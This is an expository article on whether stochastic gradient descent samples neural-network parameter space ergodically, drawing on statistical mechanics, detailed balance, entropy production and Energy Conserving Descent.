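# Does stochastic gradient descent explore parameter space ergodically?

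## The ergodic assumption in physics and in neural-network training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, in a way that depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts the parameters at random values and changes them in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of training examples. Each setting of the parameters is a point in parameter space, which has one axis for each parameter, and a training run is a path through that space. Large networks usually have many more parameters than they need to fit their training examples, so a huge number of points come close to the lowest possible loss. At some of these points the network generalizes, meaning that it also does well on new examples, while at others it does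 poorly on them. Researchers still disagree about why SGD so often ends at points that generalize.

Some explanations of what SGD finds borrow an assumption from physics. Roughly, a process is ergodic if, in the long run, it spends a fixed share of its time in each region open to it, wherever it starts. Physicists often assume that an isolated gas does this, and that each region's share is proportional to its volume. If SGD explored the low-loss part of parameter space in the same way, what training finds could be predicted from the regions' volumes without following the path of a training run.

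### Phase space and Liouville's theorem

A mechanical system with n degrees of freedom has n position coordinates q and n momenta p. Its complete state is a point in a phase space of 2n dimensions. For an isolated system without friction, a single function H(q, p), the Hamiltonian, gives the total energy and also fixes the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Under these equations the energy never changes, because the contributions from q and p to dH/dt cancel. The state therefore stays on a surface of constant energy, which has 2n − 1 dimensions. The motion also preserves volume in phase space (the Liouville measure), a result known as Liouville's theorem. A cloud of starting states expands at a rate equal to the divergence of the velocity, which is a sum of terms ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, each of them zero. The cloud can therefore stretch and fold into thin filaments without changing volume.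 The theorem does not hold for systems with friction or for gradient descent, which contracts volume as it runs down into a minimum.

Liouville's theorem supplies a natural probability distribution on the energy surface. The motion does not preserve ordinary surface area, so Lebowitz and Penrose (1973), in *Modern ergodic theory*, weight each small patch of the surface by the volume of a thin pillbox that extends from it to the neighbouring surface at energy E + dE. The pillbox is taller, and the patch counts for more, where the energy changes more slowly from place to place. The distribution that is uniform in this weighted area is the microcanonical distribution, which gives equal probability to equal volumes at the same energy. The motion leaves this distribution unchanged.

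A single system need not visit its energy surface in these proportions. Boltzmann introduced the ergodic hypothesis in 1871, and in Maxwell's wording the system will in time "pass through every phase which is consistent with the equation of energy". Rosenthal and Plancherel proved in 1913 that this is impossible if taken literally, because no path covers every point of an energy surface with more than one dimension. Under the modern definition, an ergodic system only has to spend the right proportion of its time in each region.

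### Invariant, ergodic and mixing

An invariant measure is a probability distribution that a step of the process doesn't change. For a random process such as SGD, if P(θ, A) is the probability that a step from the point θ lands in the region A, then a distribution μ is invariant when μ(A) = ∫ P(θ, A) μ(dθ) for every region A. A process can have many invariant measures. Gradient descent without noise has one for each minimum of the loss, which puts all the probability on that minimum, because a step that starts there stays there.

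Ergodicity is a statement about a process together with one of its invariant measures. Follow a path x₀, x₁, x₂, … and average some quantity f along it. The process is ergodic if, for almost every starting point, the time average converges to the average over the measure:

(1/k) Σ f(xᵢ) → ∫ f dμ as k → ∞.

"Almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero. If f equals 1 inside a region and 0 outside, the formula gives the fraction of time spent in the region, which equals the region's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) also gives an equivalent definition, that the space cannot be divided into two parts of positive probability such that a path starting in either part stays there forever. A mechanical system is ergodic exactly when the microcanonical distribution is the only invariant distribution with a density on the energy surface.

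Mixing is a stronger property than ergodicity. The encyclopedia's example is a shot of scotch stirred into a glass of water. The stirring is mixing if every part of the glass eventually holds scotch in the same concentration. In symbols, μ(TₙB ∩ A) → μ(A)μ(B), where TₙB is the region that B occupies after n steps. In an ergodic process, time averages do not depend on the starting point. In a mixing process, the distribution of the state at a single late moment does not depend on it either, and the mixing time is how long it takes to reach that point. The difference matters for neural networks because people normally keep the parameters from the end of a run, not an average over the whole run.

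A weight on a spring shows that a system can be ergodic without mixing. Its Hamiltonian is ½ω(p² + q²), so its energy surface is a circle, and the state moves around the circle at constant speed. It spends time in each arc in proportion to the arc's length, so the oscillator is ergodic. But it does not mix, because a cluster of starting states stays together and returns to where it began after every period 2π/ω.

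Two such oscillators with no link between them preserve phase-space volume, by Liouville's theorem, and so have an invariant measure, but they are not ergodic. The total energy E = E₁ + E₂ fixes a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional phase space. Because E₁ and E₂ each keep their initial value, every path stays on a two-dimensional torus inside that surface. Time averages can therefore differ from microcanonical averages. Under the microcanonical distribution, E₁ is equally likely to have any value between 0 and E, so its mean is E/2. If the first oscillator starts with nine tenths of the energy, the time average of E₁ is 0.9E however long one waits.

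Physicists used to believe that any slight coupling between the oscillators would make the system ergodic by letting energy pass from one to another. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam simulated a weakly coupled system in 1955 and found that most of the energy appeared to stay in a few modes. Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser then proved that, in general, a weak enough coupling leaves most paths on slightly deformed tori. But Sinai outlined a proof that gases of hard spheres are ergodic, and according to the encyclopedia, Simányi completed a general proof around 2010. So even in physics, ergodicity has to be established case by case, and any extra conserved quantity that varies over the energy surface rules it out. Some systems that are not ergodic still approach equilibrium as thermodynamics predicts, because a few averages can reach their predicted values even if the full state never explores the whole energy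 surface.

### SGD as a random process

SGD replaces the conserved energy with a loss that it tries to reduce. Let L(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. At each step SGD draws a random minibatch of S examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, L_B, and moves against it:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L_B(θₖ),

where η is the learning rate. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average. The difference between them is the gradient noise, and its spread follows from how much the examples disagree. If gᵢ is the gradient on example i, the covariance matrix is

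C(θ) = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ,

and the noise in a minibatch of S examples has covariance of about C(θ)/S. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, give an extra factor of 1 − S/n, which is close to 1 for small batches and falls to zero when the minibatch is the whole dataset. Two properties of C will matter repeatedly. It changes from place to place, and it is much larger in some directions than in others.

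For small learning rates one can replace the discrete steps with a continuous process. Let each step take a time η. Its random part then has covariance η²C/S, which is (η/S)C per unit of time. With T = η/S this gives

dθ = −∇L dt + √(T C(θ)) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of many small independent kicks. The noise level T resembles a temperature, in that halving the batch size raises it exactly as much as doubling the learning rate. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, list the limits of this approximation: it leaves out momentum (a common addition to SGD that carries over part of the previous step), and it breaks down for large batches.

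Plain SGD has no momenta and no conserved energy, so the argument for the microcanonical distribution does not carry over. The usual substitute is the Gibbs distribution, which in physics describes a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature τ:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/τ).

A Gibbs distribution still gives equal volumes equal probability at equal loss. SGD would produce one if the noise had the same strength c in every direction and at every point, so that C = cI, with I the identity matrix. Probability would then flow downhill at a rate −p∇L and spread at a rate −(cT/2)∇p. These two flows cancel everywhere if p is proportional to exp(−2L/(cT)), which is a Gibbs distribution with τ = cT/2. (The loss must also rise fast enough at large θ for the total probability to be finite, and theorists often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to ensure this.) Real gradient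 noise does not have this form. Huang and Deng conclude that SGD often settles instead into a steady state in which probability keeps circulating, like water in a stirred tank.

### Who relies on the assumption

If the Gibbs distribution did apply, it would explain a good deal in a simple way. Near a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, and the total probability of the surrounding basin is proportional to exp(−L_min/τ)/√det(∇²L), where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives, so the distribution favors flat, wide basins. If two minima have equal loss but one is twice as wide as the other in each of 100 directions, the wide one is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as probable. With many thousands of directions, differences in volume could outweigh almost every other factor in training.

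Zhang and colleagues used this competition between depth and width to explain generalization. They scored each minimum by an effective free energy, in which a large width can make up for a higher training loss, and argued that the minimum with the lowest free energy dominates predictions when data are scarce relative to parameters. In their explanation, SGD moves towards wide minima because its gradient noise is strongest in the steep directions, not because it acts as a thermal sampler.

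Bayesian interpretations of SGD lead to the same formula. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over parameters and reweights it by how well each setting fits the data, which gives the posterior. When the loss is a negative log-probability, the posterior has the form of a Gibbs distribution. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that SGD would sample at a temperature proportional to its noise scale if the gradient covariance were constant and proportional to the identity. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) empirically compare how often SGD arrives at a given function with how often random parameters that fit the data produce it.

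Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, explain the appeal of assuming that training samples the posterior. Under this assumption, the architecture makes simple functions abundant in parameter space, and the optimizer only has to pick low-loss parameters fairly. They think this strong form of what they call the volume hypothesis is probably false for real networks, but they defend weaker forms.

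Statistical-mechanics theories of learning depend on the assumption most directly. In *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2020) analysed training on the full dataset with weight decay of strength γ and artificial noise of equal strength in all directions. In this protocol, called Langevin training, the weights approach a Gibbs distribution as the learning rate goes to zero and the training time to infinity. This distribution is a Bayesian posterior whose prior gives each weight a variance of τ/γ. They then assume ergodicity, so that the network's output averaged over training time equals the posterior mean, which they can calculate. Their best evidence is that the calculations match the networks they trained. They also found that outputs lose their correlation with earlier values much faster than weights do,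 but they concede that a short measured correlation time does not prove ergodicity.

More recent theory routinely takes the same step. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) uses the distribution that results from "Langevin training of the weights until equilibrium", and *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) interprets one set of equations both as Bayesian inference and as the stationary distribution of Langevin training. In *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on Gaussian processes and feature learning, an ensemble of networks can come from many runs with different starting points, or from one run stopped at different times after equilibrium. Ergodicity would guarantee that the two are interchangeable.

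All of these derivations concern artificial noise. Extending them to ordinary SGD requires a further argument, which some authors replace with an assumption. *Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem* (2025) treats SGD as ergodic on the condition that its noise comes from a distribution with positive density around zero, so that perturbations of every small size can occur. Minibatch sampling alone does not meet that condition, because a finite dataset contains finitely many minibatches and each step therefore has only finitely many possible outcomes.

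*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) reverses the usual explanation and argues that networks generalize because SGD is not ergodic. A network that explored its whole parameter space would lose all memory of its initial values. In this account, training with surplus parameters instead stays within a subspace that the initialization determines, and this confinement limits the fitting of noise. The two explanations make opposite predictions about whether the initial values matter.

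### Four separate claims

"SGD explores parameter space ergodically" bundles together claims that need different evidence:

1. Training forgets its start. After enough steps, the distribution of parameters is the same whatever the initial values were.
2. The long-run distribution is a known one, either equal probability for equal volume at the same loss or the Gibbs distribution.
3. Training reaches that distribution within the number of steps that people actually run.
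4. Each of these may hold for the functions that networks compute while failing for their parameters.

A process can have almost any combination of these properties. The two oscillators have a known invariant distribution, but their behavior always depends on where they started. A process with uneven noise can lose its dependence on the starting point and settle into a distribution with no known formula. Langevin training has the Gibbs distribution as its limit by construction, yet Scherlis and Belrose describe its mixing times for deep networks as unrealistically long. Barriers are one reason to expect slow mixing. With noise of equal strength in all directions, the typical time to cross a barrier of height ΔL grows like exp(ΔL/τ), so a barrier twenty times the temperature τ multiplies the wait by about 500 million. Practitioners also tend to lower the learning rate during training, which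 changes the target distribution and can freeze the parameters well before they reach it.

The claim about functions is the easiest to satisfy, because many parameter settings give the same function. A toy network that computes y = abx behaves identically with a = 2, b = 3 and with a = 1, b = 6, so a process that never moved between those two points could still sample the product ab correctly. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) build their theory on this distinction in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*. They assume that the loss on any given example, averaged over an endless run at a fixed learning rate, is the same from almost every starting point, but they do not expect SGD to have a single ergodic measure over the weights.

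To support their assumption, they trained four copies of VGG16, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. The paths of the second-layer weights differed widely between runs, but test accuracy settled into the same range in all four. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because the assumption concerns the loss on every example, and two networks with the same accuracy can misclassify different images.

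## Why gradient training is not a Hamiltonian system

Gradient descent has no momenta to pair with the weights, so it does not obey Liouville's theorem, under which volume in phase space is conserved. The argument for giving equal volumes equal probability starts from that theorem, so it does not carry over to gradient descent. Volume in weight space changes at a rate that depends on the curvature of the loss.

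### How fast training contracts volume

Take a small cloud of starting points with volume V. Under any smooth flow, the relative rate at which V changes equals the divergence of the velocity. For gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise, the velocity is −∇L, so

(1/V) dV/dt = −tr(∇²L).

The trace is the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions. Near a minimum no curvature is negative, so the cloud shrinks if at least one is positive.

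A gradient step of finite size η multiplies the cloud's width by 1 − ηh in a direction of curvature h, and its volume by the product of these factors. With two parameters, curvatures of 1 and 0.1, and η = 0.1, one step multiplies the volume by 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. After 100 steps, about 10⁻⁵ of the original volume is left, whereas a Hamiltonian flow would preserve all of it.

Gradient descent does not always contract volume. At a saddle, the loss curves downward in some directions, and volume grows if those curvatures outweigh the others. With curvatures of −1 and 0.1 and the same learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the volume by 1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089. Large steps can also expand a cloud, since 1 − ηh is below −1 wherever h exceeds 2/η. Itin (2026) notes in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* that training on the full dataset tends to drive the largest curvature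 up to about 2/η. In that direction, the cloud flips from side to side and hardly contracts.

Momentum might seem to bring back the missing half of phase space, because the state of training then includes a velocity v for each weight. But the momentum used in training comes with friction:

dθ/dt = v,  dv/dt = −∇L − γv.

With velocities scaled so that each weight has unit mass, the divergence is −γ per weight, so for d weights phase-space volume contracts at the rate γd. This rate does not depend on the curvature, so it is the same at a minimum and at a saddle. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) derive the friction γ from the usual update rule, in which a fraction β of the previous velocity carries over to the next step. In their continuous model, γ = 2(1 − β)/(η(1 + β)). For the common choice β = 0.9, this shrinks the volume by a factor of 0.900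 per weight per step. Calculating directly from the discrete rule gives a factor of exactly β. With only 1,000 weights, one step leaves about 10⁻⁴⁶ of the volume. The contraction disappears only at β = 1, and some sampling methods deliberately use this frictionless, energy-conserving motion.

Despite this contraction, SGD need not end at a single point. The cloud contracts if all its members are trained on the same minibatches, but separate runs draw different ones, and their gradient noise pushes them apart. A stationary distribution, if there is one, balances contraction against this spreading. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, this distribution is the Gibbs distribution, so the failure of Liouville's theorem doesn't refute explanations based on volume. But those explanations must derive their probabilities from the noise, whereas in mechanics they follow from the equations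 of motion.

### Volume depends on how the weights are written

Volume in phase space also doesn't depend on the choice of position coordinates. If Q = 2q replaces q as the position, the matching momentum becomes P = p/2, so the area dQ dP equals dq dp. Every canonical change of coordinates, meaning one that keeps Hamilton's equations in the same form, preserves volume.

Volume in weight space, by contrast, depends on the choice of coordinates. Let w be a positive weight, and suppose that every value from 1 to 4 gives the same low loss. The interval from 2 to 4 has twice the volume of the interval from 1 to 2. If we write w = e^u and train u instead, the network can compute the same functions as before (for positive w), but both intervals now have length ln 2. A Gibbs distribution in w therefore makes the upper interval twice as probable as the lower one, while a Gibbs distribution in u makes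 them equally probable. The probabilities differ because the change from w to u stretches some regions more than others. Multiplying all the weights by one constant would change every volume by the same factor and leave the relative probabilities the same.

The training path changes too. Gradient flow in u gives du/dt = −w L′(w), so w moves at −w² L′(w) instead of −L′(w). Rewriting the weights therefore changes both the measure and the process that is supposed to sample it, and in general the two changes do not cancel.

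Bayesian versions of the volume argument avoid part of this ambiguity by weighting volume with a prior distribution, often the one used to initialize the weights. A region's prior probability stays the same when the coordinates change. But someone has to choose the prior, whereas the Liouville measure comes from the dynamics. Even with a fixed prior, whether SGD samples regions in proportion to their prior probability is an open question.

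### Detailed balance

In a stationary, or invariant, distribution, as much probability enters each region as leaves it. Detailed balance also requires the flow between any two regions to be equal in both directions. If equal numbers of people move from Paris to Rome, from Rome to Madrid and from Madrid to Paris each year, the three populations stay constant, but detailed balance fails because people circulate. Physical systems in thermal equilibrium satisfy detailed balance, so a film of their fluctuations looks statistically the same when run backwards.

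For SGD near a minimum, one can calculate exactly when probability circulates. Let L = ½θᵀHθ, where every curvature in the Hessian H is positive, and let the gradient noise have a constant covariance C. With the noise level T = η/S, the flow of probability, or current, is

J = −Hθ p − (T/2) C∇p.

The first term is the drift downhill and the second is the spreading due to noise. The stationary distribution is a Gaussian cloud around the minimum, and its covariance Σ satisfies

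HΣ + ΣH = TC.

The left side is the rate at which the drift narrows the cloud, and the right side is the rate at which the noise widens it. For a Gaussian, ∇p = −Σ⁻¹θ p. Substituting this into the formula for J gives

J = −RΣ⁻¹θ p,  where R = HΣ − ½TC = ½(HΣ − ΣH).

The current therefore vanishes only if H and Σ commute. In that case TC = 2HΣ, so H also commutes with C. Conversely, if H and C commute, then Σ = (T/2)H⁻¹C solves the equation and commutes with H. So there is no circulation exactly when H and C commute.

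This condition is easier to picture along the directions in which H is diagonal, with curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on. There

Rᵢⱼ = (T/2) Cᵢⱼ (hᵢ − hⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ).

Probability circulates in the plane of two such directions if their curvatures differ and the noise in one is correlated with the noise in the other. Stronger noise in one direction is not enough to cause this circulation. The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, with curvatures of 1 (steep) and 0.1 (flat).

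| Gradient noise | Variance in the flat direction ÷ variance in the steep one | Circulating current | Gibbs distribution of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, uncorrelated (C ∝ I) | 10 | No | Yes |
| C ∝ H | 1 | No | No |
| C ∝ H² | 0.1 | No | No |
| Equal strength, correlation 0.5 | 10 | Yes | No |

Detailed balance is thus a weaker condition than having a Gibbs distribution. If C is proportional to H, nothing circulates, but the cloud is equally wide in all directions, even if their curvatures differ. This case can arise in ordinary linear regression, where the gradient on an example is its error times its input. If the average size of the errors doesn't depend on the input, the covariance of these gradients is proportional to the average of xxᵀ, which is the Hessian.

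Kunin and colleagues assumed that C is proportional to H in trained networks and tested the consequence on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They kept training an already trained network on the ImageNet collection of photographs and projected its path onto two directions, one about six times as sharply curved as the other. A Gibbs distribution would give the flatter direction about six times the variance, but the path spread about equally along both. This is only one two-dimensional view of one network, but Feng and Tu observed a larger departure from the Gibbs distribution, with more variance in steep directions than in flat ones, as in the third row of the table.

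The calculation ignores the fact that, in real networks, C changes from place to place and many curvatures are zero. The parameters never move along a direction that has neither curvature nor noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives this as one way SGD differs from a Bayesian learner, which would not get stuck along a flat direction.

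### From limit cycles to measured currents

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, brought stationary currents to wide attention in machine learning. They measured the covariance of the gradient noise in several small image classifiers. Only 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions carried noticeable noise, and its strength varied enormously among those. They defined a potential Φ from the logarithm of the stationary distribution and showed that it equals the loss only if the noise is uniform. SGD would then favor the minima of Φ, which can differ from those of the loss. They also argued that the most likely paths are closed loops, called limit cycles.

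The evidence for loops was indirect. They trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded the weights after each pass. The changes in the weights had more slow oscillations than pure noise would, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods. Both would also appear without any loops, because a weight in a nearly flat direction drifts back to its average very slowly. In their clearest illustration, where paths circle a saddle point, they added by hand a rotating force that cannot be the gradient of any loss.

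Chaudhari and Soatto also inferred too much when they derived loops from the assumption that the circulating part of the motion preserves volume, because such motion need not return to its starting point. Kunin and colleagues made this objection using a model with momentum, in which the current rotates in the plane of position and velocity for each curvature direction, at a rate set by the curvature. With many unrelated rates, the combined path never closes and fills a surface, much as two uncoupled oscillators with unrelated frequencies fill a torus. They saw noisy rotations like these in ResNet-18. However, a weight on a spring in a warm fluid rotates in the same plane even at thermal equilibrium, and physicists account for this by reversing velocities when they reverse time. The rotations are therefore weak evidence that SGD is out of equilibrium.

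Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, measured currents in the weights. They started from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution drifts and spreads. In a physical fluid, the same collisions cause both friction and random kicks, so the response to a force is proportional to the strength of diffusion. This proportionality is the Einstein relation. In SGD, the learning rate sets the response to the gradient and the disagreement between examples sets the diffusion, so the two need not be proportional. Volume depends on the coordinates used for the weights, but a current that is nonzero in one set of coordinates is nonzero in all of them, so changing coordinates cannot repair the mismatch.

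They ran SGD for 10 to 100 million steps on two small problems: a seven-parameter network that fits a noisy curve, and a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 490 weights. To detect circulation, they added up the signed area that the path swept out around the minimum in the plane of each pair of weights. This area grew steadily, at rates close to those predicted from the matrix R. Without currents, the clockwise and counterclockwise contributions would have cancelled on average.

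They also computed the entropy production σ, which here is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a stretch of the path and the probability of the same stretch in reverse. Its average is zero under detailed balance and positive otherwise, and it was positive in both problems. According to a theorem from the physics of small systems, exp(−σ) must average exactly 1. The measured average was within 0.02% of 1 for the curve-fitting network and within 2% for the classifier. This is good evidence that the Fokker–Planck description works close to a minimum. But the learning rates were very small and the curve-fitting loss had a single minimum, so the tests don't show how SGD moves between distant solutions.

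One of their results complicates attempts to infer the long-run distribution from the loss alone. The theory is simplest if SGD draws each minibatch independently, but practitioners usually shuffle the data and use every example once per pass. With shuffling, most of the noise cancels over a full pass. The variance of the weights, measured at the end of each pass, was about four orders of magnitude smaller with shuffling, and the center of their distribution moved slightly away from the minimum of the loss.

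Adhikari and colleagues used this cancellation to build SGWORLD, a modified SGD that comes close to equilibrium. It makes one shuffled pass through the data, adds artificial noise of equal strength in all directions, and corrects for the shift of the center. At small learning rates the artificial noise is much larger than the remaining minibatch noise, which approximately restores the Einstein relation. They compared SGWORLD with the standard method, which adds artificial noise and draws a fresh minibatch at every step. On a three-parameter problem with an exactly known target distribution, the calculated error fell as η⁶ for SGWORLD and as η² for the standard method, so halving the learning rate cuts the error by a factor of 64 instead of 4. Without the correction for the shifted center, most of this advantage disappeared.

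Currents do not by themselves prevent ergodicity. In the quadratic example above, the cloud's long-run distribution does not depend on its starting point, whether or not H and C commute, provided the noise reaches every direction. Currents do undermine the claim that the long-run distribution is a known thermal one. They can also persist after the training loss has stabilized, as Huang and Deng point out, so a flat loss is poor evidence of equilibrium.

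### Irreversibility from finite steps

Gradient flow contracts volume, but one can still run it backwards and recover the starting point exactly. A step of finite size loses even this property. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, compare four ways to measure the loss. The simplest possible example, L = ½θ² with a start at θ = 1 and η = 0.1, shows how each works:

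- Discretization error compares the step with gradient flow over the same time. The step lands at 0.9 and the flow at 0.905.
- Time renormalization compares one step with two steps of half the size, which land at 0.9025.
- Time-reversal asymmetry takes a step forward and then a step with the sign of η reversed. The round trip ends at 0.99, not at 1.
- Entropy production compares the probability of the step with that of its reverse. From 0.9 the next step leads to 0.81, so a move back to 1 would need a random kick of 0.19, while the move from 1 to 0.9 needed none.

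The last measure, entropy production, needs some artificial noise, which Ziyin and colleagues add and then shrink to zero. Ordinary SGD has a finite number of possible steps from each point, so the reverse of a step often has probability zero, which would make the entropy production infinite.

After suitable rescaling, all four measures agree to leading order in η. Each corresponds to the same extra term in the loss, so that gradient descent approximately follows gradient flow on

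L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

In the example, flow on this effective loss reaches 0.9003, much closer to the actual step than flow on L. The derivation assumes that the updates are smooth and behave like the gradient of some function. Ziyin and colleagues checked the agreement numerically on a quadratic problem, where the four measures coincide at small learning rates but diverge at larger ones.

With minibatches, the average squared length of the minibatch gradient replaces ‖∇L‖². That average equals ‖∇L‖² + tr(C)/S, so the extra term also pushes the weights towards places where the gradient varies less between examples. Like volume, the term depends on the coordinates used for the weights, because stretching an axis changes the length of the gradient, though rotating the axes does not.

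This kind of irreversibility differs from a circulating current because it arises even in training without noise. Itin looked for time asymmetry in convolutional networks trained on small photographs. The test measures how the curvature changes between consecutive parameter settings, using a quantity that switches sign if their order is reversed. The average was not zero, so forward and backward pairs were statistically different. Itin does not assume that every network had reached a stationary distribution, and slow, continuing training progress could explain some of the asymmetry.

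### The learning rate is not a temperature

Ziyin and colleagues warn that treating the learning rate η as a temperature "may be quite misleading". Heating a fluid strengthens the random kicks on a particle but does not change the force that makes it drift, whereas raising η strengthens both the kicks and the drift. They add that a higher learning rate can lead to less fluctuation.

They trained a small two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, replacing 5% of the target symbols at random to keep the gradients noisy. After 1,000 steps, they raised the learning rate fivefold, lowered it fivefold or left it unchanged, and trained for another 1,000 steps. They measured fluctuation as the squared length of each update divided by the learning rate. The higher learning rate led to lower fluctuation in the transformer but higher fluctuation in a linear model. Their explanation is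 that a linear model has a single minimum and can only fluctuate more around it, while a transformer has many flat directions along which it can move to a region with less fluctuation.

The experiment supports the warning more firmly than the explanation. It used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain SGD, with three runs per schedule and too few steps to support strong conclusions about a stationary state. Because the measure divides by η, it would have risen fivefold if the updates had simply scaled with the learning rate, so a fall is surprising. The updates themselves may still have grown, as long as their squared length grew less than fivefold. Kunin and colleagues found a related effect in ResNet-18 with SGD and momentum, where the distance from the starting point grew with a smaller exponent at higher learning rates because successive movements tended to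 cancel.

Some researchers still find a temperature useful. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes the stationary behavior of plain SGD as a trade-off between the training loss and the entropy of the weights, with a temperature that depends on the learning rate η but is not simply proportional to it. In networks too small to fit their data, the temperature changes smoothly with the learning rate. In networks with surplus parameters, it drops rapidly to zero at low learning rates, because the gradient noise fades near a global minimum and the weights can converge. The entropy estimate may be biased in so many dimensions, and the study varied only the learning rate, not the batch size. Even if the description holds, it does not establish detailed balance, since a stationary state with circulating currents can satisfy similar relations.

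## Training methods designed to sample a known distribution

A few training methods have a long-run distribution that is known in advance. In some, a Hamiltonian determines the distribution, as it does for an isolated gas. Others set it by adding noise of a chosen strength. Plain SGD lacks these features and would need them for the analogy with physics to hold. Even for methods that have them, researchers can rarely prove that a run reaches the distribution in a practical time.

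### Energy Conserving Descent

A ball rolling without friction in a bowl never settles, which is why ordinary training with momentum includes friction. De Luca and Silverstein (2022), in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, removed the friction and found another way to slow the weights down. Let U(θ) = L(θ) − L₀, where L₀ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, and let p be a vector with one momentum for each of the d weights. The Hamiltonian of their method, Energy Conserving Descent, comes from relativistic physics:

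H(θ, p) = √(U(U + |p|²)).

Its value E stays constant, so |p|² = E²/U − U at every point of the path. Hamilton's equations give dθ/dt = pU/E, and therefore

|dθ/dt|² = U(1 − U²/E²).

The squared speed never exceeds U, so the weights slow to a halt as U approaches zero, although they lose no energy. They cannot stop at a poor local minimum, where U is still well above zero.

Because the motion is Hamiltonian, it preserves phase-space volume, and the microcanonical distribution is invariant. To get a distribution over the weights alone, one adds up the momenta that have energy E at each θ. These form a sphere in d dimensions with an area proportional to |p|ᵈ⁻¹. The shell between the energies E and E + dE is thinner where H rises faster with |p|, and that rate of increase is the speed. The density is therefore

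ρ(θ) ∝ |p|ᵈ⁻¹ / |dθ/dt|.

At low loss, the momentum sphere is larger and the weights move more slowly. Both effects raise the density. For U well below E, the formula becomes ρ ∝ U^(−d/2). With 100 weights, halving U raises the density by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

There are also far fewer points at low loss. In a quadratic bowl, the volume between U and U + dU grows as U^(d/2−1) dU, which cancels nearly all of the preference for low loss and leaves a probability proportional to dU/U. Values of U between 0.001 and 0.01 are then as probable as values between 0.01 and 0.1. If L₀ is exactly the minimum, the total probability diverges at U = 0, and the weights slowly approach the minimum without reaching it. The volumes of equally deep basins are proportional to 1/√det(∇²L), which gives the same preference for flat basins as in the Gibbs distribution.

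Conserving energy is not enough to produce this behavior. Ordinary frictionless motion, with H = ½|p|² + L, also conserves energy, but its density over parameters is proportional to (E − L)^((d−2)/2). In a quadratic bowl with a minimum loss of zero, the most likely loss is then half the total energy E, so the network would never train.

De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, switched to the simpler Hamiltonian H = Uᵃ|p|², which gives ρ ∝ U^(−ad/2). The exponent a matters most in large networks. Suppose that L₀ lies below the true minimum by an amount Δ. In a bowl with equal curvature in all directions, the loss typically exceeds its minimum by

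Δ(d − 1)/(1 + d(a − 1)).

With a million weights and Δ = 0.001, this is about 1,000 for a = 1 but only 0.001 for a = 2.

### Bounces and the mixing time

These calculations show that ρ is invariant. However, ρ predicts where runs end up only if the motion also mixes, which De Luca and Silverstein assume. But they found that the weights can fall into long-lived orbits at high loss, so they added random bounces. A bounce gives p a new random direction but keeps its length. Since H depends on p only through its length, a bounce changes neither the energy nor the invariant distribution. The idea comes from billiards, where collisions with round obstacles drive neighbouring paths apart. Bounces happen at fixed intervals and whenever the loss has gone too long without reaching a new low. The 2023 version instead rotates p by a small random angle at every step.

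The case of a single weight shows why bounces are necessary. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* that the momentum never reaches zero, so it can never change sign. Without bounces, the weight keeps moving in one direction forever if L₀ is below the true minimum.

De Luca and Silverstein tested the volume formula on a function of two variables with two equally deep basins. One basin was about half as sharply curved as the other in both directions, so the formula predicted it would attract 1.93 times as many runs. The motion did not mix without bounces. With them, the ratio over about 1,000 runs from a single starting point came within about 11% of the prediction. This is direct evidence, though only in two dimensions, that the method can sample by volume.

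They also warn that a region's large volume does not guarantee that training will reach it quickly. Their example is a box with a tiny hole that leads to a much larger space. Nearly all the volume lies outside the box, but a particle inside may take arbitrarily long to hit the hole. They think this picture is too pessimistic for training, because gradients pull the weights towards minima and the weights move quickly through regions of high loss. But they offer no general guarantee, and they expect that the mixing time of a complicated system usually has to be measured.

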